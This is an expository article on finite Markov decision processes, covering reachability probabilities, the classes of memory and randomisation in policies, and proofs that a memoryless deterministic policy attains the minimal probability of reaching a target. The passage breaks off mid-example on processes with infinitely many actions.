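# When memory or randomisation helps to reach a target in a Markov decision process

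## Markov decision processes and the probability of reaching a target

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in partly random surroundings. At each step the agent picks an action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard studied the model in the 1950s for problems in operations research, and it has since spread to economics, robotics and reinforcement learning. Computer scientists use it to verify systems that involve chance, such as randomised protocols and unreliable hardware. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) is a standard account of that use. Engineers also use the model to compute controllers. In a real-world trial described in *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), computed controllers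 for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks outperformed the existing hand-designed ones.

Many questions about such a process reduce to the probability that it ever enters a given set of states, called the target. The agent may want to reach the target (a message arrives) or avoid it (a robot hits someone). The probability depends on the agent's policy, the rule that picks each action. A policy may use the full history of the process, and it may choose actions at random. A classical theorem shows that neither ability helps in a finite, fully observed process: some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state does as well as any other, whether the aim is to maximise or minimise the probability of reaching the target. When one of the theorem's premises fails, memory or randomisation can become necessary.

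### States, actions and policies

A finite Markov decision process consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set of actions, and, for every state s, action a and state t, the probability P(s, a, t) that taking a in s leads to t. For a given s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 if a is enabled in s, meaning that the agent can use it there, and to 0 otherwise. Every state has at least one enabled action, so the process never halts. A state meant to be final has an action that leads back to it.

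A process with three states is enough to show most of the ideas. In the starting state s the agent has two actions, "retry" and "gamble":

| Action in s | Probability of reaching goal | Probability of staying in s | Probability of ending in dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| retry | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| gamble | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The states goal and dead each have a single action, "wait", which leaves the state unchanged. On its own, "retry" behaves like a program that keeps sending a message over a noisy line. Baier and colleagues use such a program as an example, in which each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9.

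A run is an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions in which every step has positive probability. A history is a finite prefix of a run that ends in a state. For example, "s, retry, s, retry, s" is the history of two failed attempts. A policy assigns to every history a probability distribution over the actions enabled in its last state. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy always assigns probability 1 to a single action. Other classes of policies fall between these and the general case.

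*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the verification program Storm, uses a narrower definition, in which a policy can depend on the whole history but can't choose actions at random. This restriction doesn't change the optimal probability of reaching a target, but only because of the theorem, so a proof of the theorem has to start with policies that can use both history and randomisation.

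### From a policy to a probability

As long as nobody has fixed a policy, "the probability of reaching the goal" has no meaning, because nothing settles how often the agent retries. Once there is a policy σ, every step has a definite probability. Write σ(a | h) for the probability that σ gives to action a after history h. If h ends in state s, then the next step consists of action a and new state t with probability

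σ(a | h) · P(s, a, t).

Fixing a policy turns the process into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices. Its states are histories, so it is infinite even when the original process has only three states. Under a memoryless policy, the probabilities of what happens next are the same for all histories that end in the same state. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replace the infinite chain with a finite one on the original state set S, which has the same reachability probabilities.

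The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A single infinite run usually has probability 0, so we assign probabilities to sets of runs. The set of all runs that begin with a given history has the probability of that history. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, this assignment extends uniquely to every event built from such sets by complements and countable unions.

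"The run reaches T" is one of these events. Every run that reaches T begins with exactly one history that ends in T without having visited T before. There are countably many such histories, so the probability of reaching T is the sum of their probabilities.

For the policy that always retries, these are the histories with no failure before the success, with one failure, with two, and so on:

0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.6² · 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.

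The agent reaches the goal with probability 1 even though not every run reaches it, because a run in which every attempt fails has probability 0. Under the policy that always gambles, only one history reaches the goal, so the probability of reaching it is that history's probability, 0.6.

The process is small enough to work out for every policy at once. A run that starts in s can miss the goal in two ways. It can stay in s for ever, which takes an endless series of failed retries and so has probability 0, or the agent can gamble and lose. Let q be the probability that the agent ever gambles. Then the probability of reaching the goal is exactly

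1 − 0.4q,

however the policy uses the past and however many coins it tosses. No policy can do better than 1 or worse than 0.6. A policy that tosses a fair coin before each attempt to choose between the two actions comes out in between, at 5/7, or about 0.71.

### Extremal probabilities and attainment

Pr(s, σ) denotes the probability that a run from s under policy σ ever enters T. The maximal reachability probability from s is the supremum of Pr(s, σ) over all policies σ, that is, the smallest number that no policy exceeds. The minimal reachability probability is the infimum, the largest number that no policy falls below. Both always exist because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but this does not guarantee that some policy attains them. A policy attains the supremum or infimum if Pr(s, σ) equals it exactly.

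The retry-or-gamble process shows the difference if the number of retries is limited. Suppose the agent chooses a number n in advance, as large as it likes, then retries up to n times and gambles only if every attempt fails. It reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.4 · 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.76 for n = 1, 0.856 for n = 2 and about 0.998 for n = 10. The supremum over these policies is 1, but none of them attains it. Always retrying does attain it, but is not one of these policies because it sets no limit on retries.

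Whether an optimum exists thus depends on which policies are allowed. The full class is infinite, but any finite class has an optimum, since the largest of finitely many numbers is always one of them. The class of memoryless deterministic policies is finite. With k actions and m states it has at most kᵐ members, and for the three-state process it has just two. Junges and colleagues first give the harder result, that the supremum over this class equals the supremum over all policies. Because the class is finite, one of its policies attains that supremum.

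### Avoiding a target

If T contains the unsafe states, we want the run never to enter T. Under any policy, the probabilities of entering and avoiding T add up to 1, so if the maximal probability of reaching T is at most ε, every policy avoids T with probability at least 1 − ε. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives this as the reason for computing maximal probabilities in safety work. If T instead contains states we want to reach, the minimal probability gives the corresponding guarantee, because every policy reaches T with at least that probability.

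These guarantees also apply when the choices are not made by a well-meaning agent. Baier and colleagues point out that the choices may represent the order in which parallel processors happen to run, or the behaviour of an unpredictable user. A recent example is *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), which checks policies written by large language models. One sample question is whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. The paper compares each policy with the maximum and minimum over all policies.

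In the small example, let dead be the unsafe state. The probability of ending there is 0.4q, so the maximum is 0.4 and every policy stays safe with probability at least 0.6. Avoiding dead and reaching the goal are different events, because an endless series of failed retries avoids both states. Their minimal probabilities are both 0.6 here only because such a series has probability 0. In other processes, an agent can avoid both states for ever.

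### End components

An end component consists of a set of states and some of the actions enabled in them. It includes at least one action for each state, none of these actions can lead outside the set, and together they make every state reachable from every other. A policy can therefore stay in an end component forever and visit every state in it.

Take two rooms, p and q. The action "cross" always leads from p to q and from q to p. A second action, "leave", is available only in q and leads to the target with probability 0.75 and otherwise to a dead state. The set {p, q} with the two "cross" actions, but without "leave", is an end component, because an agent that only crosses will go back and forth forever.

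The minimal probability of reaching the target is 0 from both rooms, and the agent attains it by crossing between them for ever. The maximal probability is 0.75 from both, since an agent in p can first cross to q and then leave. Le Roux and Pérez (2017), in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, note more generally that any two states of the same end component have the same maximal reachability probability. This is because the agent can get from either state to the other with probability 1 and continue from there.

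The state s of the earlier example is not in any end component, because "retry" can lead to the goal as well as back to s, and if repeated, it eventually leads to the goal. Luca de Alfaro proved the general result, which Baier and colleagues use throughout. Under every policy, with probability 1, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component. A policy with a positive chance of never reaching the target must therefore have a positive chance of settling into an end component that contains no target state.

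### The theorem and its premises

In a finite Markov decision process with target set T, a single memoryless deterministic policy attains the maximal probability of reaching T from every starting state. There is also a memoryless deterministic policy, usually a different one, that attains the minimal probability from every starting state. Katoen states both parts of the theorem in this strong form, where the policy does not depend on the starting state.

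Storm relies on this result. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The players choose only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. The full game has about 22,500 states and infinitely many policies, yet Storm returns a single table of choices and the maximum winning probability, 0.6314. In one position of a smaller version, picking one kind of fruit gives a 19/24 chance of winning and picking the other gives 20/27. The table for that version lists the first choice, regardless of how the game reached that position.

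In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) use Storm to produce short certificates for upper and lower bounds on both extremes. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the certificates are sound. The paper defines the extremes over tables only, so the theorem is also needed to extend a certified bound to policies that use memory and randomisation.

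It rests on six premises:

1. The states and actions are finite in number.
2. There is one target set, and entering it once is enough.
3. There is no deadline. With a single step left in s, gambling would be the better choice.
4. The policy can see the current state.
5. There is one probability to optimise, with no second requirement to meet alongside it.
6. There is no opponent. One policy makes all the choices, and everything else happens with fixed probabilities.

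The fourth premise is easy to overlook, because a model can contain information that the agent lacks. Baier and colleagues illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant may then switch. If the state includes where the car is, the best table is to keep the first door if it hides the car and switch otherwise, which wins with probability 1. A real contestant cannot follow that table without knowing where the car is, and wins with probability 2/3 by always switching or 1/3 by always keeping the first door.

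## The classes of policy and which can imitate which

The theorem compares the smallest class of policies, those that assign one fixed action to each state, with the class of all policies. Several other classes lie in between, and classical results convert a policy of one class into a policy of another that behaves in the same way. One such result removes the need for history, and another removes the need for randomisation. The two results use different definitions of "the same way", which limits what can be proved by combining them.

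### Four kinds of memory

There are two more kinds of policy besides the memoryless ones and the general ones, which we now call history-dependent. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the number of steps taken so far.

A finite-memory policy has finitely many memory values. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) describes such a policy by an initial memory value and two rules. One rule chooses the action from the current memory value and state. The other chooses the next memory value from the current memory value, the state and the action. For example, the policy that retries up to three times and then gambles needs four memory values, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures. A policy with a single memory value is memoryless.

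In Katoen's definition, histories contain only states and the memory update ignores the action. This makes no difference for deterministic policies, because the policy determines every past action. A randomised policy, however, may need to depend on the outcomes of its earlier random choices.

Each of the four kinds can be deterministic or randomised. Every memoryless policy is also a Markov policy and a finite-memory policy, and all of these count as history-dependent, since a history-dependent policy may ignore the history. A single process shows that the four classes are all different. The only action at the start leads to route 1 with probability 0.3 and to route 2 with probability 0.7. Both routes lead to a state s at time 2. In s the agent can choose between actions a and b, and both leave it in s.

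| What the policy does in s | Classes it belongs to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| always a | all four | it ignores the past |
| always a after route 1, always b after route 2 | finite-memory, not Markov | two memory values can record the route, but the clock shows the same time on both |
| b at times 4, 9, 16, 25 and all later squares, otherwise a | Markov, not finite-memory | with m memory values the pattern starts to repeat within m steps, but the gaps between squares keep growing |
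| b at the squares after route 1, always a after route 2 | history-dependent only | it needs both the route and the clock |

Randomisation would not help a finite-memory policy produce the squares. If a randomised finite-memory policy produced them with probability 1, we could fix one possible outcome for each of its random choices and get a deterministic finite-memory policy that also produces them.

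A clock cannot replace a single bit of memory, even though it takes infinitely many values. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) explains that the policy does not control the clock and so cannot store anything in it. The paper also considers policies with a clock and one extra bit, which would be enough for the last row of the table.

Randomisation enlarges each of these classes. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose its action whenever it is in s is memoryless, but no deterministic policy has the same effect, even with unlimited memory, because a deterministic policy always chooses the same action after a given history.

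### Conflicting names

Different papers use the same words for different classes. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, call a rule "memoryless" if it depends on the state and the time, which makes it a Markov policy in today's terms. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, call a policy "Markovian" only if it depends on the state alone, which makes it memoryless.

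The abbreviation "MD" is just as easy to misread. In operations research it usually stands for "Markov deterministic", while *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* uses it for "memoryless deterministic". The claim that MD policies are good enough is therefore weaker under the first meaning than under the second, because a Markov policy can still use a clock.

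### Replacing the history with a clock

Derman and Strauch proved that for every policy there is a Markov policy with the same probability of being in any given state and taking any given action at any given time. Fix a starting state i and let σ be any policy. Write Xₙ for the state at time n and Aₙ for the action. The Markov policy σ′ chooses action k in state j at time n with probability

σ′(k | j, n) = Pr_σ(Aₙ = k | Xₙ = j).

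In words, we look at all the histories that put the agent in j at time n and take the average of what σ does after them, weighted by their probabilities. If σ never leads to j at time n, any choice will do. The theorem states that for all n, j and k

Pr_σ′(Xₙ = j, Aₙ = k) = Pr_σ(Xₙ = j, Aₙ = k).

The proof is by induction on n. At time 0 the agent is in i under both policies, and σ′ gives each action the same probability as σ by definition. Now suppose the equation holds at time n. Under σ, the probability of being in j one step later is

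Pr_σ(Xₙ₊₁ = j) = Σ Pr_σ(Xₙ = l, Aₙ = k) · P(l, k, j),

where the sum runs over all states l and actions k. This step is valid because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The same formula holds for σ′, and by assumption its terms are the same, so the two policies lead to j at time n + 1 with equal probability. Multiplying that probability by σ′(k | j, n + 1) gives the probability of being in j and taking action k. This is true for σ′ because it is how σ′ acts, and for σ because it is how we defined σ′. The equation therefore holds at time n + 1.

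The result carries over to reachability if the target is absorbing, meaning that a run that enters it stays there for ever. A run has then reached the target by time n exactly if it is in the target at time n. The two policies give this the same probability for every n, so they also have the same probability of ever reaching the target, which is the limit as n grows. We can always make the target absorbing without changing the probability of reaching it, because that probability doesn't depend on what happens after the first visit.

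The copy loses the connection between what happens at different times. For example, in the process with two routes, the original policy plays a after route 1 and b after route 2. At time 2 its copy plays a with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.7, whichever route the run took.

| Route and first action in s | Original policy | Markov copy |
|---|---|---|
| route 1, then a | 0.3 | 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09 |
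| route 1, then b | 0 | 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 |
| route 2, then a | 0 | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| route 2, then b | 0.7 | 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 |

In both columns route 1 has a total probability of 0.3, and so does action a. Only the combinations differ.

This is why we have to make the target absorbing before we copy the policy. Suppose route 1 passes through a target state, and in s action a now leads to a dead end and b to a second target state. The original policy always reaches the target. If we leave the process as it is, the copy reaches the target with probability only 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.79. If we make the target absorbing first, only runs on route 2 reach s, so the copy always plays b there and reaches the target with probability 1.

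Two more features of the copy matter for the theorem about tables. First, the original policy in this example was deterministic and the copy is not, so the construction can replace memory with randomisation. Second, the copy depends on the starting state. Suppose states p and q both lead to s in one step, and a policy plays a in s if the run started in p and b if it started in q. At time 1, the copy for p always plays a and the copy for q always plays b, so no single Markov policy can imitate the original from both starting states.

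### Tossing all the coins in advance

An agent can randomise in two ways. It can toss coins as it goes along, or it can draw a complete deterministic policy at random before the run begins and then follow it. Kuhn's theorem, from game theory, states that the two methods are equivalent for an agent with perfect recall, one that never forgets what it has observed and done. Equivalent means that every event has the same probability under both methods, including events that link different times. Kuhn proved this for games on finite trees, and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite games (Randour 2025, *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*).

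Foo and Schipper (2025) state the theorem in a form that shows perfect recall is also necessary. Suppose an agent must act twice and draws one of the plans "a both times" and "b both times" with equal probability. An agent that randomises at each step instead can match this if it recalls its first action, by choosing a or b with equal probability and then repeating its choice. If it cannot recall its first action, it plays a with probability p the first time and, independently, with probability r the second time. The probabilities of "a, a" and "b, b" are then p · r and (1 − p) · (1 − r), which cannot both be 1/2. An agent following a history-dependent policy in a Markov decision process always has perfect recall.

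To turn an initial draw into a step-by-step policy, we find the deterministic policies in the draw that could have produced the history so far. The new policy chooses action a with probability equal to the share of these policies that choose a next, weighted by their probabilities in the draw. In the retry-or-gamble process, suppose the agent draws "always retry" or "always gamble" with probability 1/2 each. The equivalent step-by-step policy tosses a fair coin at the first attempt. If that attempt is a retry and fails, only "always retry" could have produced the history, so the new policy retries from then on. It reaches the goal with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 5/7 for a policy that tosses a fair coin before every attempt. Strauch and Veinott (1966) proved in *A property of sequential control processes* that a single step-by-step policy can always replace an initial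 draw among memoryless deterministic policies. The replacement may need memory, as it does in this example.

The opposite direction is the one we need for the theorem. Maitra and Sudderth, in *Randomized Strategies and Terminal Distributions*, prove it for a single decision-maker by generating all the random numbers beforehand. Let x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) be a sequence of independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. After a history h of n steps, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each action a, with length σ(a | h), and take the action whose segment contains xₙ. For any particular sequence x, this is a deterministic policy σₓ. If we draw x at random, each action has exactly the probability that σ gives it, whatever the history, and so

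Pr(s, σ) = the average of Pr(s, σₓ) over all x.

For the fair coin in the retry-or-gamble process, drawing x amounts to drawing the number n of retries before the first gamble, with probability 1/2 for n = 0, 1/4 for n = 1, 1/8 for n = 2 and so on. Averaging the earlier formula 1 − 0.4 · 0.6ⁿ with these weights gives 1 − 0.2 / (1 − 0.3) = 5/7, as it should.

An average can't be greater than all the numbers in it, or less than all of them, so at least one σₓ reaches the target with at least the probability of σ, and at least one with at most that probability. Randomisation therefore never raises a maximum or lowers a minimum. Maitra and Sudderth point out that this is true for any bounded, measurable payoff that depends on the run. *Optimality of pure strategies in stochastic decision processes* also applies this averaging argument to various criteria and classes of policies. The argument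 doesn't require the agent to see the state. *Randomness for Free* (2010) notes that if σ depends only on what the agent observes, so does every σₓ.

The argument covers only a single quantity. If a policy has to meet two requirements at once, one σₓ may do well on the first and another on the second, and randomisation can become necessary.

### Why finite memory breaks the equivalence

σₓ depends on an endless list of random numbers, which no finite memory can hold. Main and Randour worked out what becomes of Kuhn's theorem when all policies must have finite memory. A finite-memory policy can use randomness in three places: in the choice of the initial memory value, in the choice of actions, and in the memory updates. The paper compares all the combinations and counts two policies as equivalent only if they give every event the same probability. One state with two actions, a and b, that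 both lead back to it is enough to separate the classes.

If only the initial value is random, the agent in effect makes Kuhn's initial draw, but from a finite list of deterministic policies. Such an agent cannot reproduce a policy that tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step. Each deterministic policy on the list produces a single sequence of actions, so at least one infinite sequence has positive probability. Under the coin-tossing policy, every infinite sequence has probability 0, because its first n actions have probability 1/2ⁿ.

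Policies with random actions and a fixed initial value are more powerful, but they also have a limit. Consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start without revealing the result. After heads it chooses between a and b with a fair coin at every step, and after tails it plays b for ever. The probability that it never plays a is 1/2. But a long series of b's never rules out heads, so the next action always has some chance of being a: 1/4 at the start, 1/6 after one b, 1/10 after two and 1/18 after three. A policy with a fixed initial value and deterministic updates has finitely many memory values, and therefore only finitely many probabilities for a. To imitate the agent, these must all be positive, but then a has at least some fixed chance at every step and eventually occurs with probability 1 instead of 1/2.

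Random updates let the agent toss a new hidden coin each time it has played a, which a random initial value and random actions cannot do even together. But random updates alone cannot randomise the first action. The most general class requires random updates and either a random initial value or random actions, and adding the third kind of randomness makes no difference.

One half of Kuhn's theorem still holds for finite-memory policies, in that a policy with random actions can always reproduce an initial draw among finitely many of them. Its memory can record which of the policies are still compatible with the actions so far. However, Main and Randour construct processes in which reproducing a policy with n memory values and a random initial value requires at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory values if only the actions are random.

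These differences between the classes don't change the best or worst probability of reaching a target in a finite, fully observed process, because every class contains the tables, and tables attain both. Randour makes the general point that classes that differ in what they can produce can still do equally well on a particular objective.

### Replacing the clock with an average

A Markov policy still needs a clock. Laroche and colleagues show when we can do without it, by averaging over time as well as over histories. Let v(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s before the process ends, and let v(s) be the expected number of visits to s. The memoryless copy takes a in s with probability

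v(s, a) / v(s).

If these expected numbers are finite, the copy has the same ones.

Consider the agent that draws "always retry" or "always gamble" with equal probability. If the process ends when it reaches goal or dead, "always retry" makes 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 visits to s on average, counting the start, and "always gamble" makes one. The expected number of visits is therefore 1.75 and the expected number of gambles is 0.5, so the memoryless copy gambles with probability 0.5 / 1.75 = 2/7 at every attempt. Like the original, the copy has probability 1/2 of ever gambling and reaches the goal with probability 0.8.

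The proof rests on a balance equation. The expected number of visits to a state j is the probability of starting there plus the expected number of moves into it:

v(j) = Pr(X₀ = j) + Σ v(l, k) · P(l, k, j).

By the definition of the copy, v(l, k) is v(l) times the probability that the copy takes k in l. After this substitution, the equation contains only v and the copy's transition probabilities. If we repeatedly substitute the equation into itself, the right-hand side becomes the copy's expected number of visits to j during the first n steps plus a remainder. Laroche and colleagues show that the remainder tends to 0, so the copy's expected total number of visits to j is v(j).

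The memoryless copy preserves less than the Markov copy. For example, suppose a single state has one action that loops and another that ends the run, and a policy loops three times and then stops. The policy stops on one of its four visits to the state, so its memoryless copy stops with probability 1/4 at each step. The copy takes four steps on average, but its run length varies, whereas the original always takes four. The copy also changes if later visits count for less, as is usual in reinforcement learning. If each visit counts half as much as the one before, the weighted number of visits is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 15/8 and the weighted number of stops is 1/8, so the copy stops with probability 1/15.

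Despite these losses, the result is useful for learning from recorded data. Medical records, for instance, combine the decisions of many doctors who follow different rules. Laroche and colleagues use the result to extend guarantees for some learning algorithms from data produced by a single memoryless policy to combined data like this.

Without discounting, the requirement of finite expected visits is essential. Suppose that in the same one-state process, the agent tosses a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to stop, and loops forever if it doesn't. It stops with probability 1/2. No memoryless policy can match this, because its chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is positive, the policy eventually stops with probability 1, and if it is zero, the policy never stops.

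Laroche and colleagues also give a simple test. If every memoryless deterministic policy has finite expected visits, so does every other policy. In a finite process, this condition means that a run can never enter an end component before the process ends, so the two rooms from the earlier example fail the test.

### History, clock and coins together

For a given starting state, we can combine the first two constructions. We make the target absorbing and replace any policy σ with its Markov copy, which has the same probability of reaching the target. We then generate the copy's random numbers in advance and keep a sequence that does at least as well as the average. The resulting policy is deterministic and Markov, because it needs only the state and the time n to look up xₙ and choose an action. So to find the maximum or minimum probability of reaching the target from that state, we need to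 consider only deterministic Markov policies.

A deterministic Markov policy is not yet a table with one fixed action per state, because its actions can still depend on the time. Averaging over time removes this dependence where expected visits are finite, but the resulting policy may need to randomise. Making the random choices in advance removes the randomisation but brings back the dependence on time. There are also infinitely many deterministic Markov policies, so we cannot yet be sure that one of them attains the maximum or minimum probability of reaching the target. Even a successful conversion to a table would only give a policy for one starting state.

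It remains to prove that a single policy can attain the extremal probability from every state without using history, the time step or randomisation. Imitating another policy does not achieve this, so the proof compares actions by the values of the states they lead to.

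## Why any locally best choice attains the minimum

Let x assign to each state a number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as an estimate of the probability of reaching the target T from there. If the agent takes action a in state s, the expected value of x one step later is

Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t),

where the sum runs over all states t. The Bellman operator for the minimum, B_min, turns x into a new estimate. In a target state the new estimate is 1, and in any other state it is the smallest of these expected values over all enabled actions. The operator for the maximum, B_max, uses the largest instead. Both operators are monotone: if we raise some of the numbers in x, none of the new estimates goes down.

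### Reaching the target within n steps

If we apply either operator to the zero vector, we get 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, which is the probability of reaching T in no steps at all. Each further application allows one more step. Let mₙ(s) be the minimal probability of reaching T from s within n steps, over all policies, including those that use the history and toss coins. Then m₀ = B_min(0), and we claim that

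mₙ₊₁ = B_min(mₙ).

To prove this, take a state s outside T with n + 1 steps left. A policy σ takes action a with probability σ(a | s) and moves to some state t. Whatever it does from then on, it reaches T within the remaining n steps with probability at least mₙ(t). Its total probability of success is therefore at least

Σ σ(a | s) · (expected value of mₙ after a),

summed over all actions a. This is a weighted average, so it can't be less than the smallest expected value, which is B_min(mₙ)(s). The agent can also attain that number. It takes an action with the smallest expected value and then, from the state t it arrives in, follows a policy that attains mₙ(t). The same argument with the inequalities reversed works for the maximum.

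Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, carry out this induction for expected rewards and deterministic policies. Reachability is a special case in which the agent earns a reward of 1 on entering T and then moves to a state without rewards, so it can't earn the reward twice. The weighted average extends the result to randomised policies.

In the retry-or-gamble process, the operators give these numbers for the starting state:

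| Steps allowed | Minimum | First action for the minimum | Maximum | First action for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | retry | 0.6 | gamble |
| 2 | 0.6 | gamble | 0.76 | retry |
| 3 | 0.6 | gamble | 0.856 | retry |
| 4 | 0.6 | gamble | 0.9136 | retry |

An agent trying to miss the goal should retry if it has one step left and gamble if it has more. The best policy for a limited number of steps therefore depends on how many steps remain, even in this small process.

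### The limit as a least fixed point

With more steps allowed, the probability of reaching T can only grow, and it never exceeds 1. The minima mₙ(s) therefore approach a limit w(s). This limit satisfies

w = B_min(w),

which makes w a fixed point of the operator, a vector that the operator leaves unchanged. To see why, take any state outside T. For each action, the expected value of mₙ tends to the expected value of w. With finitely many actions, the smallest of these expected values then tends to the smallest of their limits.

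No other fixed point is smaller than w in any state. Suppose x = B_min(x). The zero vector is at most x, and B_min is monotone, so the inequality still holds after we apply B_min repeatedly to both sides. This leaves x unchanged and turns the zero vector into m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on. Hence every mₙ is at most x, and so is w. This is an instance of Kleene's fixed-point theorem. The argument also works if B_min(x) is only at most x, and Chatterjee and colleagues use such vectors x as certificates for upper bounds.

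In the same way, the n-step maxima approach the least fixed point of B_max, which is the maximal reachability probability. For a single policy, the probability of ever reaching T is the supremum of its n-step probabilities. The maximal probability is the supremum of this over all policies, and the fixed point equals it because the two suprema can be taken in either order.

The minimum takes more work because swapping an infimum and a supremum can change the result. Every policy reaches T within n steps with probability at least mₙ(s), so it eventually reaches T with at least that probability. Since this holds for every n, no policy reaches T with probability below w(s). But the policy that attains mₙ(s) may depend on n, so we don't yet know that any single policy attains w(s).

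### Solutions that are too large

The constant vector 1 is also a fixed point of both operators, because any average of ones is 1. There can be many other fixed points. Chatterjee and colleagues use a process with three states, z, s and t, where t is the target. The agent can stay in z for ever. It has two actions in s, which we call "roll" and "go". Rolling leads to z, s and t with probability 1/3 each, and going leads straight to t.

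Rolling gives the n-step minima from s:

mₙ₊₁(s) = 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · mₙ(s) + 1/3 · 1.

Starting from 0, this gives 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and so on, with limit 1/2. This limit is the probability that an agent that always rolls reaches t, because the agent eventually leaves s with probability 1 and is then equally likely to be in z or t. Going would reach t with probability 1, so the minimum is 1/2.

If a fixed point of B_min assigns the number c to z, the equation for s is x(s) = (c + x(s) + 1) / 3, so x(s) = (1 + c) / 2. This is at most 1, so rolling remains the minimising action. The equation for z also holds, because staying there gives c and no other state has a smaller number. Every c between 0 and 1 therefore gives a fixed point. The least one, with c = 0, gives s its true minimum of 1/2, and c = 1 gives the constant vector 1.

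For this reason, a "locally best" action has to mean one that minimises the expected value of w, not of some other solution. In the earlier example with two rooms, the policy that crosses in p and leaves in q reaches the target with probability 0.75 from both rooms. This policy looks optimal by its own values, because crossing back from q to p would also give 0.75, but the true minimum is 0. Policy iteration is an algorithm that repeatedly computes the values of the current policy and switches to actions that look better by those values. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) points out that it can stop at such a suboptimal policy even in a finite process.

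### The proof for the minimum

For each state outside T, choose any action that minimises the expected value of w. Let σ be the memoryless deterministic policy that always takes the chosen action. Since w = B_min(w), we have

w(s) = Σ P(s, σ(s), t) · w(t)

for every s outside T, and w(s) = 1 for every s in T.

If we delete all the actions that σ doesn't use, each state has only one action left. In this reduced process, σ is the only policy, so its probability of reaching T is also the maximal one. We already know that the maximal probability is the least fixed point of the Bellman operator. The equation above makes w a fixed point of the operator for the reduced process, so

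Pr(s, σ) ≤ w(s).

No policy can do better than w(s), so the two sides are equal. The policy σ attains the minimum from every state at once, because we never fixed a starting state.

The proof also didn't depend on how we choose between equally good actions. Batz and colleagues pick the first one in a fixed order, but their proof doesn't use the order. For the maximum, the same rule can fail, because an agent may keep choosing equally good actions for ever without reaching the target.

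A second argument, which covers more policies, shows why taking only minimising actions attains the minimum. We can make the target absorbing and follow the value w of the current state along a run. Minimising actions are value-preserving, meaning that the expected value one step later equals the current value. If the agent starts from state s and takes only these actions, the expected value after n steps is therefore still w(s). The value is 1 in the target and at least 0 everywhere else, so the probability of being in the target after n steps is at most w(s). This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching the target.

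A random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) uses a martingale argument that allows for histories and random choices. An agent can thus switch between minimising actions at random, or according to what has happened so far, and still attain the minimum. If it has a positive chance of taking a non-minimising action before reaching the target, it does not attain the minimum, because the expected value rises at that step and no later action can bring it down.

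### Infinitely many states, but not infinitely many actions

The proof doesn't require a finite set of states. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent wants to avoid 0. In every other state it can be careful, which moves it up by one with probability 2/3 and down by one with probability 1/3, or careless, which makes both moves equally likely. The minimal probability of ever reaching 0 from state i is w(i) = 1/2ⁱ. Being careful preserves this value, since

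2/3 · 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ + 1/3 · 1/2ⁱ⁻¹ = 1/2ⁱ,

whereas being careless raises the expected value by a quarter. The policy that is always careful attains the minimum from all of the infinitely many states.

The proof uses the finiteness of each state's action set at two points. One is the step from the n-step minima to the equation w = B_min(w), which can fail if a state has infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent must choose a whole number k and then reaches the target after exactly k more steps. For any n, it can avoid the target for n steps by choosing a large enough k, so the n-step minima and their limit are all 0, even though every policy reaches the target with probability 1.

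In this example, applying B_min once more to the limit gives the correct answer, because every state after the choice already has value 1. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that the optimum can always be found by transfinite iteration, which continues past the limit, many times if necessary. In its model, which Strauch (1966) introduced in *Negative dynamic programming*, the agent can only incur costs. Minimising a reachability probability fits this model if entering the target costs 1.

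Finiteness also guarantees that a minimising action exists. Kiefer and colleagues discuss a process with a single safe state and infinitely many actions, where action i leads to a bad state with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise back to the safe state. An agent that takes actions k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and so on reaches the bad state with probability at most

1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + 1/2ᵏ⁺³ + … = 1/2ᵏ.

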